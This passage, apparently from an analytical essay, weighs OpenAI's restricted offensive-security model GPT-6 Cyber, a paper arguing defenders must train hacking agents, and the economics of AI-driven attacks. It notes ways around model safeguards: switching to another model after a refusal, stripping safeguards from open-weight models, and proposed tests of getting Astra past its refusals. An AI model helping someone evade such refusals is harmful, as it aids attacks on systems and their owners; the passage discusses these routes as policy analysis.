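A head start is useful if it lasts longer than it takes to fix a flaw and install the fix. Valsorda thought open models would catch up in one to three months. PHP needed about two months for one large repair, and Greg Kroah-Hartman expected at least 18 hard months for the Linux kernel. Judging OpenAI's policy would require knowing how many of the flaws its customers found were fixed on most machines before a freely available model could find them.

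### Should defenders train agents to attack?

In February, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues made a more general case for models like GPT-6 Cyber in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026). They argue that a shortage of skilled attackers has protected most computers, because a custom attack on an obscure system costs more than it brings in. AI agents can make such attacks profitable. If an agent spends $2 on each of 10,000 small web servers, breaks into one in 500 and earns $3,000 from each success, the attacker spends $20,000 and takes in $60,000. At $200 of human labour per server, the same campaign would lose almost $2 million.

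Zhuo and colleagues review the usual safeguards, from filtering a model's training data to restricting who can use it, and argue that none stops an attacker who controls the model. Restricted models can also leak, or others can build equivalents. They conclude that defenders need offensive agents to predict what real attackers will do.

They would still restrict those agents, and more strictly than OpenAI does. They want developers to assign each version to a tier based on its measured abilities and run it only in audited cyber ranges, which are isolated copies of real systems. Developers would then use the results to train and release models that can only defend. Daybreak Red customers, by contrast, can use the attacking model outside a sealed environment. The paper therefore supports building GPT-6 Cyber, but not necessarily distributing it this way.

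Some of the paper's assumptions about AI were out of date by November. Zhuo and colleagues thought agents might not routinely discover zero-days, and they described agents trained to do so as "underexplored". OpenAI's search then exploited 588 previously unknown Linux flaws, which strengthens their warning about attackers.

It gives less support to the paper's solution. Agents make obscure systems worth attacking, but often nobody maintains those systems. A defender's agent can predict an attack on a ten-year-old router, but it can't make the owner replace the router. The paper also responds to the objection that criminals will find agents too unreliable, arguing that criminals adopted other imperfect tools once those tools lowered costs. The UAT-10147 group's use of AI for parts of its attacks fits that argument.

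A trial could test the central claim. Half of a group of similar organisations would get an attacking agent, and the other half would spend the same money on ordinary defensive tools. After six months, an independent team would try to break into all of them. If the organisations with the agent resisted the break-ins no better than the others, learning to attack wouldn't be worth the added risk for them.

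### What attackers can use instead

Madhavapeddy's switch to DeepSeek is a small example of the main objection to restricted access. One company's refusal delayed Madhavapeddy by a few minutes. An attacker can also switch models, or remove the safeguards from an open-weight one.

But the substitute has to be capable enough for the task. Madhavapeddy had a hint and was looking for a fairly simple kind of flaw. In Anthropic's Firefox test, which was harder, two of the company's models performed very differently even though they started with the same flaws. Restricting the best models probably does little to protect badly maintained web servers and more to protect browsers and phones.

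A second substitute for GPT-6 Cyber is OpenAI's own widely available Astra. If attackers can get around Astra's refusals, restricting GPT-6 Cyber achieves little. Researchers could test this by trying to get Astra to do the work that Daybreak Red allows. They could also give the best open-weight model OpenAI's budget and see how many of the 588 new Linux flaws it finds. If it found most of them, the restriction would mainly inconvenience defenders.

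### Comments on GPT-6 Cyber itself

The day after GPT-6 Cyber's release, Andrew O'Shei, a developer who teaches at Université Paris 8, commented on it in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* (2026). O'Shei calls the restriction a practical response, because open access would invite misuse faster than maintainers can review code, but worries that the restriction protects companies that can afford demanding compliance contracts, while the independent projects they depend on receive the reports.

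The point about money is only partly right, because individuals can also apply to Daybreak and OpenAI offers some projects expert help through Patch the Planet. The point about who receives the reports is stronger. Giving every maintainer GPT-6 Cyber wouldn't solve that problem, since Netty's maintainers said that finding flaws was no longer what held them up. A good way to measure the restriction's effect would be to compare how long small projects and large companies take to release fixes for flaws that Daybreak customers report. If small projects take much longer, the restriction has given their users little protection.

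O'Shei also writes that finding a flaw takes "the exact same reasoning" as writing an exploit for it. Opus 4.6 is a counterexample, because it found the Firefox flaws but almost always failed to exploit them. If the two skills are separable, a company could in principle offer a model that finds flaws well but exploits them badly. That would suit many small projects, although they would lose the working exploit that proves a report is real.

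Eric Wallace, an OpenAI researcher, told the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop that customers worried about causing something like the Hugging Face break-in while testing their own companies. OpenAI therefore included a simulation of that incident in the model's training. This addresses a real concern about well-meaning approved users, but it does nothing to stop an approved user from deliberately giving the model a target they have no right to attack.

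OpenAI's plan to use data from Daybreak Blue sessions caused anger, and some researchers feared that OpenAI would use their work to train a competitor to their own businesses. Fouad Matin, a safety lead, responded by telling Johnson that members could still opt out of training and that OpenAI would use the data only to prevent abuse. The researchers' fear was reasonable, because the original message had said "to improve our models, including to help strengthen safeguards".

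A researcher who uses a hosted model to study an unfixed flaw also reveals the flaw to the company that runs the model. If many defenders use the same service, its records become a valuable collection of zero-days. Defenders who build their work around one model also depend on the company's terms, and can lose access if the company rejects their application or closes their account. Attackers can avoid both problems by running an open-weight model.

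OpenAI could make these risks easier to judge by publishing how many applicants it rejects, how many accounts it suspends for misuse, and how many of those decisions it later reverses. Many confirmed cases of misuse would suggest that the vetting is too lax, while many reversals would suggest that it keeps out defenders who need the tools.
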